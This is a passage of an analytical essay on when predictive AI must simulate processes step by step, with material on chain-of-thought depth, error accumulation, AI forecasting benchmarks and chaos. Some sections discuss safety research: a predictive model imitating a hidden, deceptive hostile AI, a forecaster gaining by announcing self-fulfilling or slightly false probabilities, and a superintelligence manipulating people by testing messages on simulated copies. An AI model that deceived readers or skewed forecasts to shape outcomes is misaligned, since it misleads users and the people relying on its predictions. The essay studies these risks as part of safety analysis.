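Each further step took two or three more layers. If that continued, a 100-layer network of this kind could predict about 35 steps ahead. The networks also did better when they predicted one row at a time and used each prediction as input for the next, which adds depth in the same way as a chain of thought.

A network can sometimes work out a rule from incomplete evidence. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) uses Rule 150, which makes a cell black when an odd number of the three cells above it are black. The network received no training feedback on its prediction for one of the eight possible three-cell patterns. Changing any single cell of a pattern reverses the result, so copying the answer from the most similar patterns always gives the wrong prediction for the one without feedback.

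Gray trained a two-layer transformer to predict four steps in a row. A wrong guess for the hidden pattern caused errors in later rows, where training did check the predictions. The network recovered the missing entry in only 8 of 80 runs at first, but with longer training it succeeded in 47 of 60 runs on the patterns where it had failed. On a rule with 32 patterns, 8 of them hidden, all ten runs succeeded, but none did when the network trained on single steps.

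*Reconstructing cellular automata rules from observations at nonconsecutive times* (Elser, 2021) solves a related problem without training a network. Elser's program searches for a rule and a set of missing rows that fit together. It recovered Rule 30 from two rows of 30 cells, five steps apart. Both studies are about finding a rule, and a network or program still has to run the rule after finding it.

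### Current models without written steps

The networks in these experiments are tiny compared with current language models, which can do much more in a single pass. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had to answer without writing any reasoning. The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
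|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM1k) | 84 | 97 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| N-hop lookup | 63 | 100 |
| Test-case prediction | 54 | 98 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| Hash | 4 | 20 |

Liu and colleagues classify school mathematics as inherently serial because each solution consists of arithmetic operations that depend on one another. Astra's 97 per cent is consistent with this because their claim is about problems that can grow without limit, while real school problems need only a few operations. But the result shows that we can infer little from such a classification about questions of ordinary length.

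Astra also made no mistakes on chains of up to ten lookups, where each result determines the next item to look up. It may have enough layers to do ten lookups in sequence, and the doubling method used to find routes between towns could reduce the number of sequential steps. It scored low on Sudoku and hashing. A hard Sudoku can require a long series of deductions, and hash functions scramble their input over repeated rounds of simple operations. Having too few layers could explain the low scores, but the tests did not separate this from other possible causes.

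In a further test, the researchers appended the numbers 1 to 500 to each question as filler. The network processes this text in the same pass as the question, so the filler adds work but hardly lengthens the longest chain of calculations. Astra's score still rose by about 12 percentage points on competition mathematics and about 4 on hashing. More parallel work can therefore partly replace serial steps on questions of this size.

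GPT-4 predicted the output of programs more accurately when it wrote out its steps. CRUXEval, a benchmark that Alex Gu and colleagues published in 2024, tests whether models can predict the output of short Python functions. GPT-4 answered fewer than 70 per cent correctly without written reasoning and about 80 per cent with it. Test-case prediction appears to be a similar task. If so, Astra's 98 per cent suggests that newer models no longer need to write out steps for short programs. It is not evidence about long programs, which can run for far more steps than they have lines of code.

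### Errors in long calculations

Writing out every step removes the limit on depth, but a model can make a mistake at any step. If it gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent and never corrected, it completes n steps correctly with probability pⁿ. At 99.9 per cent accuracy per step, it completes 1,000 steps correctly about 37 per cent of the time.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with a 50 per cent chance of no error |
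|---|---|
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

A model that makes a tenth as many errors per step can run correctly for about ten times as many steps, but on a test of single steps, the difference between 99.9 and 99.99 per cent accuracy would be hard to notice. Akshit Sinha and colleagues made this point in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which tested how well models carry out many steps, separately from planning and knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired words with whole numbers. At every turn, the model had to look up the numbers for the words it received and add them to a running total.

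Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even when smaller ones were nearly perfect on the first turn. Models made more mistakes on later turns when the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier ones, so the errors were not independent. Larger models still showed this effect, but models trained to reason in writing before answering largely avoided it. When models had to process many words in a single turn, GPT-5 with written reasoning completed more than 1,000 steps, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432.

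Processors can compute a running total in parallel by adding numbers in pairs, so the problem is not inherently serial. The experiment measured how reliably models carry out many steps, whether or not a shortcut exists.

Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues showed that error correction can make very long runs reliable. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, they tested their system on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Solving the puzzle with 20 discs takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and the system made every one correctly.

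The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, and made a fresh set of calls for each move. Each call included a strategy for the puzzle and the information needed for the next move, rather than a long history that might contain errors. The system discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were often signs of confused reasoning. It then collected answers until one was three votes ahead.

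Voting works so well because errors become much rarer with each vote added to the required lead. Suppose each answer is correct with probability 0.99 and, in the worst case, all the wrong answers agree. Each added vote then makes errors about 99 times rarer. With a required lead of three votes, voting picks the wrong answer about once in 99³, or 970,000, steps, so the chance of finishing the puzzle without an error is about 34 per cent. With a lead of four, it picks the wrong answer about once in 96 million steps, and the chance rises to 99 per cent. The calculation assumes that calls err independently, so voting gives little protection against a mistake the model makes every time.

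The puzzle has a shortcut. Counting the zeros at the end of a move's number in binary identifies which disc to move. For example, 1,000 is 1111101000 in binary, which ends in three zeros, so move 1,000 uses the fourth-smallest disc. Meyerson and colleagues had the model ignore such shortcuts and work through the moves, so their result is evidence that language models can carry out long simulations accurately, though each step took several model calls.

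### Writing a program instead

When the rule and starting state are specified exactly, a model can usually do better by writing a program and having a computer run it than by writing out each step itself. To find the centre cell of Rule 30 after 1,000 steps by writing out every row, a model would have to write about a million cells, which would take nearly three hours at one token per cell and 100 tokens per second. Even if it averaged only one error per million cells, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of writing every cell correctly.

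A model that writes out the automaton one cell at a time also can't update cells in parallel, so it needs about a million passes through its layers, while a parallel computer needs 1,000 rounds.

A program for Rule 30 needs only a few lines, because the rule is a single formula. An ordinary computer can run it for 1,000 steps in well under a second, with a negligible chance of random error. The main risk is a mistake in the program. That risk doesn't grow with the number of steps, and a tester can reduce it by comparing the first few rows with known correct ones.

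The program still has to perform every step, so ten billion steps of Rule 30 would take an ordinary processor thousands of years. The program also needs a rule precise enough to write as code. If someone asks how a negotiation will go, and each side's next offer depends on how it interprets the last one, the model may have to work out each step itself, and its errors can then accumulate.

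## Which questions to a predictive AI force it to simulate

The argument that some questions force a predictive AI to simulate has four premises:

1. The answer depends on the state of a process after many steps.
2. No shortcut gives the answer at the accuracy asked.
3. The AI knows the rule and the starting state well enough for simulation to help.
4. The AI cannot look the answer up and did not learn it in training.

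If all four are true, the AI can be right only by luck unless it does serial work after it receives the question, whether in its layers, in written reasoning or in a program it runs.

To show that the AI must take the steps in order, the second premise has to rule out parallel shortcuts too.

### Objections to the premises

Some questions about a long run can be answered without working out its later states. For example, a program with no instruction that can delete a file will never delete one. How many steps count as "many" also depends on the AI. GPT-6 Astra followed chains of ten lookups without writing anything down, so it may need only an ordinary pass through its layers to predict a ten-step process.

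The hardest thing to establish is that no shortcut exists. Nobody has proved this for any particular process, so people can usually say only that they don't know of a shortcut, and a more capable AI might find one. An approximate answer can also have a shortcut when the exact answer has none.

An AI may also have the exact rule but only a rough measurement of the starting state. It can still run a simulation, but the result may be no better than a guess. In that case, the question doesn't force the AI to simulate, because simulating would not answer it.

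Storing answers only moves the work earlier, to before the question arrives. Stored answers also cover few of the possible questions because, as with the look-up tables for Rule 30, there are soon too many possible starting states to store an answer for each.

### Eight questions

| Question | Which premise fails? | How an AI can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will there be a solar eclipse in 2100? | Shortcuts and stored answers exist | Use a formula or a catalogue |
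| What is the result of a new repeated-squaring puzzle with unknown factors? | None, as far as anyone knows | Do every squaring |
| What will this 200-line program output? | Depends on the program | Read it, then run it if necessary |
| Will it rain in Paris in five days? | None clearly | Run a weather model |
| Will it rain in Paris on a named day in five months? | The starting state is too uncertain | Give the usual frequency of rain |
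| What will the mean global temperature be in 2050 under a stated emissions path? | A shortcut exists for an approximate answer | Use a simple climate model |
| Who will win an election? | The rule and starting state are too uncertain | Estimate a probability from polls |
| Will this AI agent take this action on this task? | Depends on access to the agent | Run a copy, or use its past record |

Astronomers have formulas for the positions of the Sun and Moon on any date, and published catalogues list eclipses up to the year 3000. The solar system is chaotic, but small prediction errors take millions of years to grow large, so they hardly matter over a century.

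A program's length is a poor guide to how long it runs. A 200-line program could print today's date or carry out the 80 trillion squarings of Rivest's puzzle.

To forecast rain five days ahead, the European physical model takes 960 steps and GraphCast takes 20. Stepping forward in time is the best-established method, but nobody has shown that a network could not learn to predict the fifth day directly.

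Five months is about 150 days. Even if errors doubled only every five days, as in the early atmospheric model described above, they would double 30 times and grow about a billionfold. No foreseeable improvement in measurement could compensate for that. The best available answer is the share of past years in which it rained around that date, which for Paris is very roughly 30 per cent.

The temperature question is easier, even though the date is 24 years away, because the answer is an average. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds about 0.45°C of warming. If carbon dioxide emissions on the stated path total another 800 billion tonnes by 2050, they would add about 0.36°C. Other gases and natural variation make the full calculation longer, but it doesn't require simulating the weather day by day. Scientists did need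 observations and large simulations to find the formula.

In an election, nobody knows the state of millions of voters' minds or the exact rule by which they change. Polls may still be enough to predict the winner if one candidate is far ahead.

An AI agent built on a language model is a program, so a predictor with the agent's weights and the full task could run a copy in isolation. Such agents usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies may act differently. If the copy takes a given action in 3 of 100 runs, the predictor might answer "about 3 per cent". But if the real agent will deal with live websites or people, the copy will not receive the same replies, so its behaviour may diverge from the real agent's.

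All four premises are most likely to be true together for processes that somebody has specified exactly, such as programs and puzzles. For people and the weather, uncertainty about the starting state often makes long simulations useless.

### Probabilities, refusals and waiting

An AI can avoid simulation by answering with a probability, but how useful that is depends on the question. A 30 per cent chance of rain in five months may be about the best forecast anyone can make. If the question is whether the result of a repeated squaring is odd, an AI that skips the squarings would give a probability of about 50 per cent, even though doing them would give a definite answer. A user deciding whether to pay for more computing time needs to know whether an answer is uncertain because information is missing or because the computation is unfinished.

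The AI could also decline to answer, but then it has to recognize which questions are beyond it. Ganguly argues that no agent can have a method that works out, for every chaotic system, how far ahead its own predictions stay accurate, but gives only a proof sketch. In practice, weather centres estimate how long a forecast will be useful by running the model from dozens of slightly different starting states and seeing when the results diverge. If the question is about a program, the AI can run it for up to a billion steps and decline to answer if it hasn't finished.

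We can eventually learn the weather or the result of an election by waiting, although usually too late for the answer to be useful. No event will reveal the answer to a time-lock puzzle, so somebody has to do the squarings. A guardrail that must decide whether a program is safe can't wait to see what the program does, because waiting would allow the harm.

### Chaos as a limit on superintelligence

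In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) of the AI research group AI Impacts examine whether chaos would limit even a superintelligence, which they define as a system with arbitrarily high cognitive ability or computing power that still obeys the laws of physics. They argue that for some tasks the best possible performance is not far above what humans can do. Quantum physics makes some measurement error unavoidable, and once chaos has magnified that error, no amount of intelligence can recover the lost information.

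Heninger and Johnson's main example is the weather. They write that after about ten days, simulations do worse than guessing from historical records. Current models remain useful for somewhat longer, but the argument does not depend on the exact figure. They accept that a superintelligence could often predict the statistics of a chaotic system, unless those statistics change unpredictably.

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger estimates that the uncertainty in a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disc. At that rate, an uncertainty the width of an atom grows to about 2 centimetres, nearly the width of the ball, after 12 bounces.

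AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) extends the argument to people. Chaos among neurons typically magnifies small errors in less than a second, so even the most accurate physically possible copy of a brain would soon stop matching the original. Over longer periods, good rules of thumb might predict a person's behaviour better than a detailed simulation. If so, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate someone by testing thousands of messages on a simulated copy.

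AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) calls the claim that people are unpredictable in general "clearly false". A one-second limit on predicting individual neurons is little evidence that we can't predict whether a person will go to work tomorrow.

Most respondents accept that chaos limits prediction but deny that it limits power to the same extent. One commenter on the pinball post points out that professional players catch the ball and send it up ramps that return it to the flippers. They score highly by avoiding the parts of the table where the ball is hard to predict, as Heninger acknowledged. The commenter adds that fast reactions can replace long-range prediction. For example, the plasma in a fusion reactor is chaotic, but a controller can contain it by correcting small disturbances before they grow.

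The forum post *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects to the argument on the grounds that if chaos made planning impossible, humans could not plan either. Showing that a superintelligence would have little advantage would require showing that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) also denies that AI far beyond human level would be omnipotent, so the disagreement is over how much the limits matter.

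A reply in the forum discussion of Heninger and Johnson's essay *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* suggests that limits on prediction matter more for a system that only makes predictions. Such a system cannot intervene as events unfold, for example by catching a ball or correcting a plasma. Another commenter on the LessWrong copy proposes asking a trustworthy oracle for plans that do not depend on unpredictable events. Such a plan would often be more useful than a forecast, but finding a good one means comparing actions by their consequences, which brings the system closer to the agents its designers wanted to avoid building.

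### Simulation without planning

Running a fixed rule for a long time doesn't make a system an agent. A computer running Rule 30 does not compare possible actions or favour one outcome over another, however many steps it runs.

A system might still seek more computing power to improve its predictions, but Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that a pure predictor would not turn the world into a supercomputer to do so, unless it was predicting an agent that would. They assume that the predictor makes each prediction as accurate as it can at that moment, without using early outputs to make later predictions easier. Whether training produces such a system is a separate question.

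Some choices remain, such as how much detail to include and when to stop. Designers can restrict them by fixing the time and memory available and cutting off network access. If the AI writes an ordinary program to carry out the long simulation, people can read and test the code and run it on an isolated computer. The AI then has no control over the simulation once it starts.

Written reasoning from a language model is harder to check than the run of a program. Hubinger and colleagues describe a language model's text as a prediction of what some writer would produce, so relying on a long chain of reasoning means trusting whichever reasoner the model is imitating at each step. That reasoner may change between steps, whereas a program's instructions stay the same throughout the run unless someone has written it to change them.

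### Simulated planners

Simulating a process can involve planning if the process includes people, firms or other AIs. To predict a strong chess program's exact move, a computer generally has to search through possible moves much as that program does, so it works out a winning plan even if winning isn't its goal. The same may be true of predicting how a company will respond to a competitor or how an AI agent will get around an obstacle.

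Planners can also make some outcomes easier to predict. We can be confident that the chess program will beat a beginner even if we don't know any of its moves. Knowing a planner's goal and how capable it is can let us predict whether it will succeed without simulating each step, but usually doesn't let us predict how it will succeed.

Hubinger and colleagues expect a language model to simulate distant parts of the world in less detail than the people or systems producing a text. They worry most about cases where the most likely author is a powerful AI. In 1990, someone shown an exceptionally strong chess game would have assumed that humans played it, but by 2022 such a game was almost certainly the work of a computer. Similarly, if a user asks a model to predict a complete solution to a very hard research problem, the model may infer that an AI wrote it, perhaps one trying to deceive its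 readers. Even an imperfect imitation of that AI's output could be dangerous.

The risk depends on how unlikely the request is. Suppose a model gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that humans will publish such a solution within a year, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a hidden, hostile AI exists and will publish a convincing fake. If the user tells the model to assume that the solution has appeared, the fake is ten times as likely as the real one. The model's output would then imitate the hostile AI about 91 per cent of the time.

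One remedy Hubinger and colleagues suggest is to predict shorter periods, during which a hostile AI is less likely to appear. Another is to specify a world in which AI progress has stopped, for example because a disaster has destroyed the chip factories. They also consider dividing a research problem into parts and predicting short periods of work on each part in parallel. But they warn against feeding the results into another round, because if a year's research appeared overnight, the model would assign a higher probability to an AI having produced it. This restriction is a serious problem for questions in which each step depends on the results of the one before.

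The form of the answer probably matters too. If a simulation contains planners but outputs only a probability of rain, the planners have little opportunity to influence the reader. A predicted essay or plan gives them much more. Hubinger and colleagues considered accepting only machine-checkable proofs but doubt this would be enough, because almost none of the outputs people want can take that form.

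### Answers that change the outcome

The readers of a forecast can also be part of the process it predicts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that publishes the probability of a run on a bank. If the AI announces a probability p, readers react and the true probability becomes:

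f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A forecast is self-fulfilling if f(p) = p, which is true of 10, 60 and 90 per cent. Announcing 30 per cent makes the true probability about 25 per cent, and announcing 25 per cent lowers it further. If the AI keeps correcting its forecast, the forecast approaches 10 per cent. Starting from 70 per cent, it approaches 90 per cent. All three self-fulfilling forecasts are accurate once published, but the choice between them affects whether the bank survives.

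Rewarding accuracy does not solve the problem. Under the quadratic scoring rule, which normally makes honesty the best policy, the AI expects a score of 0.82 for announcing 10 or 90 per cent and 0.52 for announcing 60. It expects 0.892 for announcing that a run is certain, which makes the true probability 94.6 per cent. The highest-scoring forecast is slightly false and makes the run more likely than any honest forecast would. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule (one that makes honesty the only best policy when forecasts have no influence) can fail in this way. For questions with two possible outcomes, they design rules that keep the error small if the forecast's influence is limited, but they show that no rule can do this for three or more outcomes.

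Hubinger and colleagues point out that such a predictor benefits from making the world easier to predict, and that a predictable world is not necessarily a good one. The safety proof for the Scientist AI design therefore requires that the effects of a released prediction do not feed back into training.

Sometimes no answer is self-fulfilling. Suppose an agent reads a forecast of whether it will press a button, and presses it only if the stated probability is below 50 per cent. Any forecast below 50 per cent makes the press certain, and any other forecast rules it out. Program D defeats a halting checker the same way. But if the readers' reaction changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one self-fulfilling answer must exist.

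A question can require several simulations when the AI's answer would affect what happens. Testing 11 forecasts, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, could take 11 simulations. These can run in parallel, but repeated corrections to a forecast must run in sequence because each one needs the result of the previous simulation.

One way to avoid the problem is to ask what would happen if nobody read the answer. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that users commit to ignoring the output whenever a random number generator gives a certain result, then ask the model to predict what would happen in that case. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that once someone reads the answer, it describes a world other than the actual one. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum competition between predictors. Each predictor gains only what another loses,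 so none benefits from making the outcome easier for all of them to predict.

Heitzig's own proposal lets the oracle influence the world but gives it no choice about how. A fixed rule determines the range of probabilities it reports. In simple cases, the range runs from the probability with no forecast to the value that repeated correction would reach. If the bank run had a 30 per cent chance with no forecast, the oracle would report "10 to 30 per cent", provided readers react to ranges in a similarly regular way.

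This range leaves out the self-fulfilling forecasts of 60 and 90 per cent. Heitzig also describes a version that includes every self-fulfilling forecast, but here it would cover at least 10 to 90 per cent and give readers very little information. Both versions require the oracle to estimate how people would react to answers it never gives, so it may have to simulate its readers.

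## How common such questions are

A claim that irreducibility is common can mean that a large share of possible rules and programs are irreducible, that a large share of natural processes are, or that many of the questions people ask can be answered only by step-by-step work. A high proportion in one of these groups is little evidence about the others. For example, almost all whole numbers have more than a thousand digits, but hardly any of the numbers people write down do.

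In 1985 Wolfram suggested that "most physical questions may be answerable only through irreducible amounts of computation". His argument is about natural processes, and he did not sample the questions that people actually ask. Researchers had shown how to build universal computers out of electric circuits, colliding spheres and networks of chemical reactions. Wolfram conceded that these constructions are arcane, and that hard problems would be rare if they arose nowhere else. He thought hard problems were common because scientists study many systems only by simulation or exhaustive search, and know few shortcuts. His examples, which a physicist might well ask about, include whether a group of bodies held together by gravity will stay stable forever, and how a long polymer must fold to reach its lowest energy.

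For rules and programs, the most direct evidence is Wolfram's later census of small Turing machines. By his restricted test, irreducibility was common among the functions the machines computed but rare among the machines themselves, so the answer depends on which are counted. Nobody has made a similar census of natural processes, and it is unclear what to count. The air in a room, for example, could be one process or an enormous number of moving molecules.

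No survey appears to have counted how many of the questions people ask need irreducible computation, so the evidence is indirect. It comes mainly from forecasting tournaments and from how much people use simulation elsewhere.

### Questions in forecasting tournaments

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark that tests people and AI systems on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Its question bank held 6,402 valid questions at the time. About a third came from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and from forecasting sites such as Metaculus. A program generated the rest by filling in templates with data series.

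| Subject | From markets and forecasting sites | Generated from data |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 551 | 137 |
| Politics and governance | 335 | 0 |
| Science and technology | 258 | 1 |
| Economics and business | 224 | 675 |
| Security and defence | 133 | 3,220 |
| Arts and recreation | 117 | 0 |
| Healthcare and biology | 82 | 215 |
| Environment and energy | 46 | 52 |
| Other | 281 | 75 |
| Total | 2,027 | 4,375 |

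Security questions make up half the bank only because one database of conflicts and protests supplied 3,220 questions. The left-hand column better reflects what people choose to ask, and more than a quarter of the questions in it are about sport.

A subject heading does not show whether a question needs simulation, so the next table lists 12 individual questions. About seven come from Karger and colleagues' benchmark. Others come from *AIA Forecaster*, a report by Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) on an AI forecasting system, and from *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a Hindustan Times account of the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup.

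| Question | What would help most |
|---|---|
| Will it be warmer at Abbeville, in France, on a given later date? | A weather model for the first two weeks, then seasonal averages |
| Will a hantavirus outbreak affect at least five people who were not passengers on the ship MV Hondius? | Case reports, perhaps an epidemic model |
| Will a certain chess player's rating rise by 1 per cent? | Her past ratings |
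| Will protests in Niger increase by 10 per cent? | Past monthly counts |
| Will core inflation be above 3 per cent next month? | Recent price data |
| Will Alphabet's share price reach $190 by December 2024? | The current price and the usual size of its movements |
| How much will Brent crude oil cost? | Current and futures prices |
| Will Grok 4 come out before the end of 2025? | Company announcements |
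| Will a US state or EU country restrict data centres? | The progress of bills |
| Will a politician blame a deepfake for losing a major election? | Past cases and news |
| Will an AI cyberattack get the blame for a $1 billion infrastructure disaster? | The frequency of similar disasters |
| Will the Cavendish variety supply less than half of banana exports before 2035? | The spread of a plant disease and growers' plans |

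The judgements on the right are rough, and the examples are not a random sample. Only the temperature question clearly calls for a step-by-step simulation, and only for the nearest date. Forecasters must answer it for eight dates, from one week to ten years ahead. In the published example, forecasts were due on 21 July 2024 and one of the later dates was 17 January 2025, so a forecaster could predict a colder day without running a weather model.

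### How AI forecasters answer them

Alur and colleagues built the AIA Forecaster at the investment firm Bridgewater. It uses language models and works in four stages:

1. Ten copies of the forecaster research the question separately. Each reads the results of one search before choosing the next, then gives a probability.
2. A supervising model looks for disagreements among the ten and runs further searches to settle them.
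3. If the supervisor is highly confident in its revised probability, the system uses it. Otherwise it uses the average of the ten.
4. A formula moves the result away from 50 per cent, because language models tend to hedge.

The formula multiplies the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by √3. For example, a forecast of 70 per cent becomes about 81 per cent.

Running ten copies adds work but hardly any serial depth, because the copies can all run at once. The searches add serial depth, since each depends on the results of earlier ones. But they are steps in researching the question, and their number has little to do with how many steps the process itself will take.

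Other successful systems work in similar ways. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 analyses by Metaculus, reports that 86 per cent of the prize-winners in an autumn 2025 tournament for bots combined several forecasts. Winners called a language model about 28 times per question, compared with 7 times for the other entrants. Of the top 15, 40 per cent explicitly calculated base rates, meaning how often similar events had happened before.

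AI forecasting systems spend much of their effort reading. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with the startup Preseen, describes how Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the writer asked a system from another startup, FutureSearch, whether the rate of colds and similar infections would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subsidiary agents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it gave a probability of 7 per cent. Its explanation avoided working through the intervening 14 years by listing conditions that would all have to hold. Scientists would have to overcome more than 200 viruses, treatments would have to pass trials in time, and enough people would have to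 use them.

None of these descriptions mentions simulating the process step by step. Alur and colleagues deliberately leave out statistical forecasting, the branch of the field that uses simulation. Some systems may still simulate, since companies keep part of their methods private and an agent that can run code could write a small simulation, for example of oil prices.

AI forecasters can also use simulations that other people have run. For example, the sensible way to predict next week's temperature at Abbeville is to look up a weather centre's forecast. The European physical model takes 1,344 steps to reach the seventh day, but the AI only has to read the result. Someone who looked only at an AI forecaster's methods would therefore underestimate how much its answers depend on simulation.

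### Scores against human forecasters

These studies use a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1, so always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. On one set of ForecastBench questions, Alur and colleagues report these results:

| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | 0.108 |
| Superforecasters | 0.111 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 0.122 |
| General public | 0.145 |

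Superforecasters are people with consistently excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The difference between them and the AIA Forecaster is not statistically significant. The test was also retrospective, so a search could return an article that revealed the answer. Alur and colleagues estimate that this happened in 1.65 per cent of search results, and found that pessimistic corrections for it barely changed the score. *AI forecasting in 2026* still treats such tests as doubtful evidence and gives more weight to questions that are still open.

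People stayed ahead of AI systems for longer on open questions. Metaculus compared a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best bots in four successive quarters, from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and the professionals scored higher every time. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that people were still ahead and projected that AI systems would pass the professionals by mid-2027.

Other evidence from 2026 suggests that the gap is closing sooner. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and used a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems have kept improving while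 the human baseline has not changed.

*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench entrants with the market prices they had received with the questions. By 11 August, 442 entrants had done worse than they would have by copying the price. None had reliably beaten it, after allowing for the 527 comparisons.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and AIs also came second and fifth. The contest covers about four months, so it does not test forecasts over several years, and its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future had already compared such successes to "exhibition results".

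According to the Hindustan Times, Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on computing power and data. His bot beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Winning this kind of contest evidently does not require enormous computing power.

### When information runs out first

Alur and colleagues also tested their system on prediction markets that were still open, with and without search. On the 64 markets that closed during the test period, it scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, which is worse than answering 50 per cent every time. The sample is small, and search gives the system more steps as well as more facts. On ForecastBench questions, search improved the score only from 0.123 to 0.114. But a model that lacks recent news cannot work it out by reasoning for longer. When Elon Musk announced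 in June 2025 that Grok 4 would come out just after 4 July, the market's estimate of a 2025 release jumped to between 95 and 99 per cent.

Some useful information never reaches the forecaster. Sornette and his colleague Dmitry Chernov examined more than 500 industrial and technological disasters and found that organizations had often suppressed warnings. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had data showing that cold weather increased damage to its seals, but managers ignored the trend.

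Even a lot of information about people may leave most of their future unexplained. In 2020 Matthew Salganik and colleagues published the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, which used data on more than 4,000 American families. Researchers had followed each family from the birth of a child and recorded nearly 13,000 variables by the time the child was nine. From these data, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the household's material hardship and whether the family would face eviction. The organizers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

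The measure of accuracy was R², which is 0 for always predicting the average and 1 for perfect predictions. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well. Three of the variables described the mother when the child was born, and the fourth described the outcome, or something close to it, at age nine.

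The teams could use elaborate machine-learning methods, but these performed only slightly better than the simple model. The data may not have included the events that mattered, there may have been too few families to learn from, or the outcomes may have depended largely on chance. In any of these cases, a longer computation on the same data would probably not have helped much.

The Music Lab experiment gives more direct evidence about chance. Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts reported its results in 2006. More than 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors chose without knowing what others had downloaded. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds" and saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

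Every world began with no downloads, but the same song soon became more popular in some worlds than in others. One song that ranked 26th among the independent listeners came first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. A few early choices could make a song in between popular, because later visitors tended to follow them.

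To predict the winner in a particular world by simulation, we would need data on who would visit, in what order, and what each person would choose. Nobody could measure all that in advance. A simulation could still estimate each song's probability of winning, but so could observing enough real worlds.

Works such as *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also describe uncertainty as irreducible. The paper cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the view that many practical tasks involve an irreducible level of uncertainty, so even very capable AI may not do much better than human experts. Unlike computational irreducibility, which enough computing power can overcome, this uncertainty remains however much computing power is available.

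### Simulation in science and industry

Tournament questions are a poor sample of what people ask computers. Scientists and engineers routinely ask about processes they have specified in detail, and answer by simulation. Some published and typical figures are:

| Use | Amount of simulation |
|---|---|
| Car crash | About 100,000 steps of a microsecond each for a tenth of a second |
| Motion of a small protein | Hundreds of billions of steps for one millisecond |
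| Checking the design of Intel's Pentium 4 | More than 200 billion clock cycles |
| Software testing at Google | About 150 million test runs a day |

Each step in a protein simulation covers only a few femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) because atoms vibrate so quickly. In 2010 David Shaw and colleagues reported simulating a millisecond with Anton, a computer they had designed for the purpose. The Pentium 4 figure comes from a 2001 account by Intel's Bob Bentley. The finished chip could run that many cycles in a few minutes, but an ordinary computer could simulate the full chip at only a few cycles per second. Intel ran separate tests in parallel on thousands of computers, so the total work was far greater than the serial depth.

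Google engineers published the software figure in 2017. If each test run counts as a question about what a program will do, Google was asking more such questions every two seconds than ForecastBench had collected in total from its markets and forecasting sites. Questions that require step-by-step simulation therefore seem rare or common depending on whose questions one counts and whether a repeated test counts as a new question.

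Epidemic models fall between engineering and forecasting. In March 2020 a team at Imperial College London simulated the spread of COVID-19 from person to person and estimated about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody changed their behaviour. Nobody could test that estimate directly, because people did change their behaviour. Estee Cramer and colleagues later compared forecasts of American COVID-19 deaths from many kinds of models and found that errors were three to five times as large 20 weeks ahead as one week ahead.

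Heavy use of simulation is evidence that people know of no better method, but not that none exists. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, trained on protein shapes measured in experiments, predicts a protein's folded shape without simulating how its atoms move as it folds. Chemists still run simulations to learn how a protein moves. Machine-learned weather models have also replaced short time steps with much longer ones. Many software test runs check short programs or repeat an earlier test after a small change, so they are weak evidence of irreducibility.

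### Simulating people with language models

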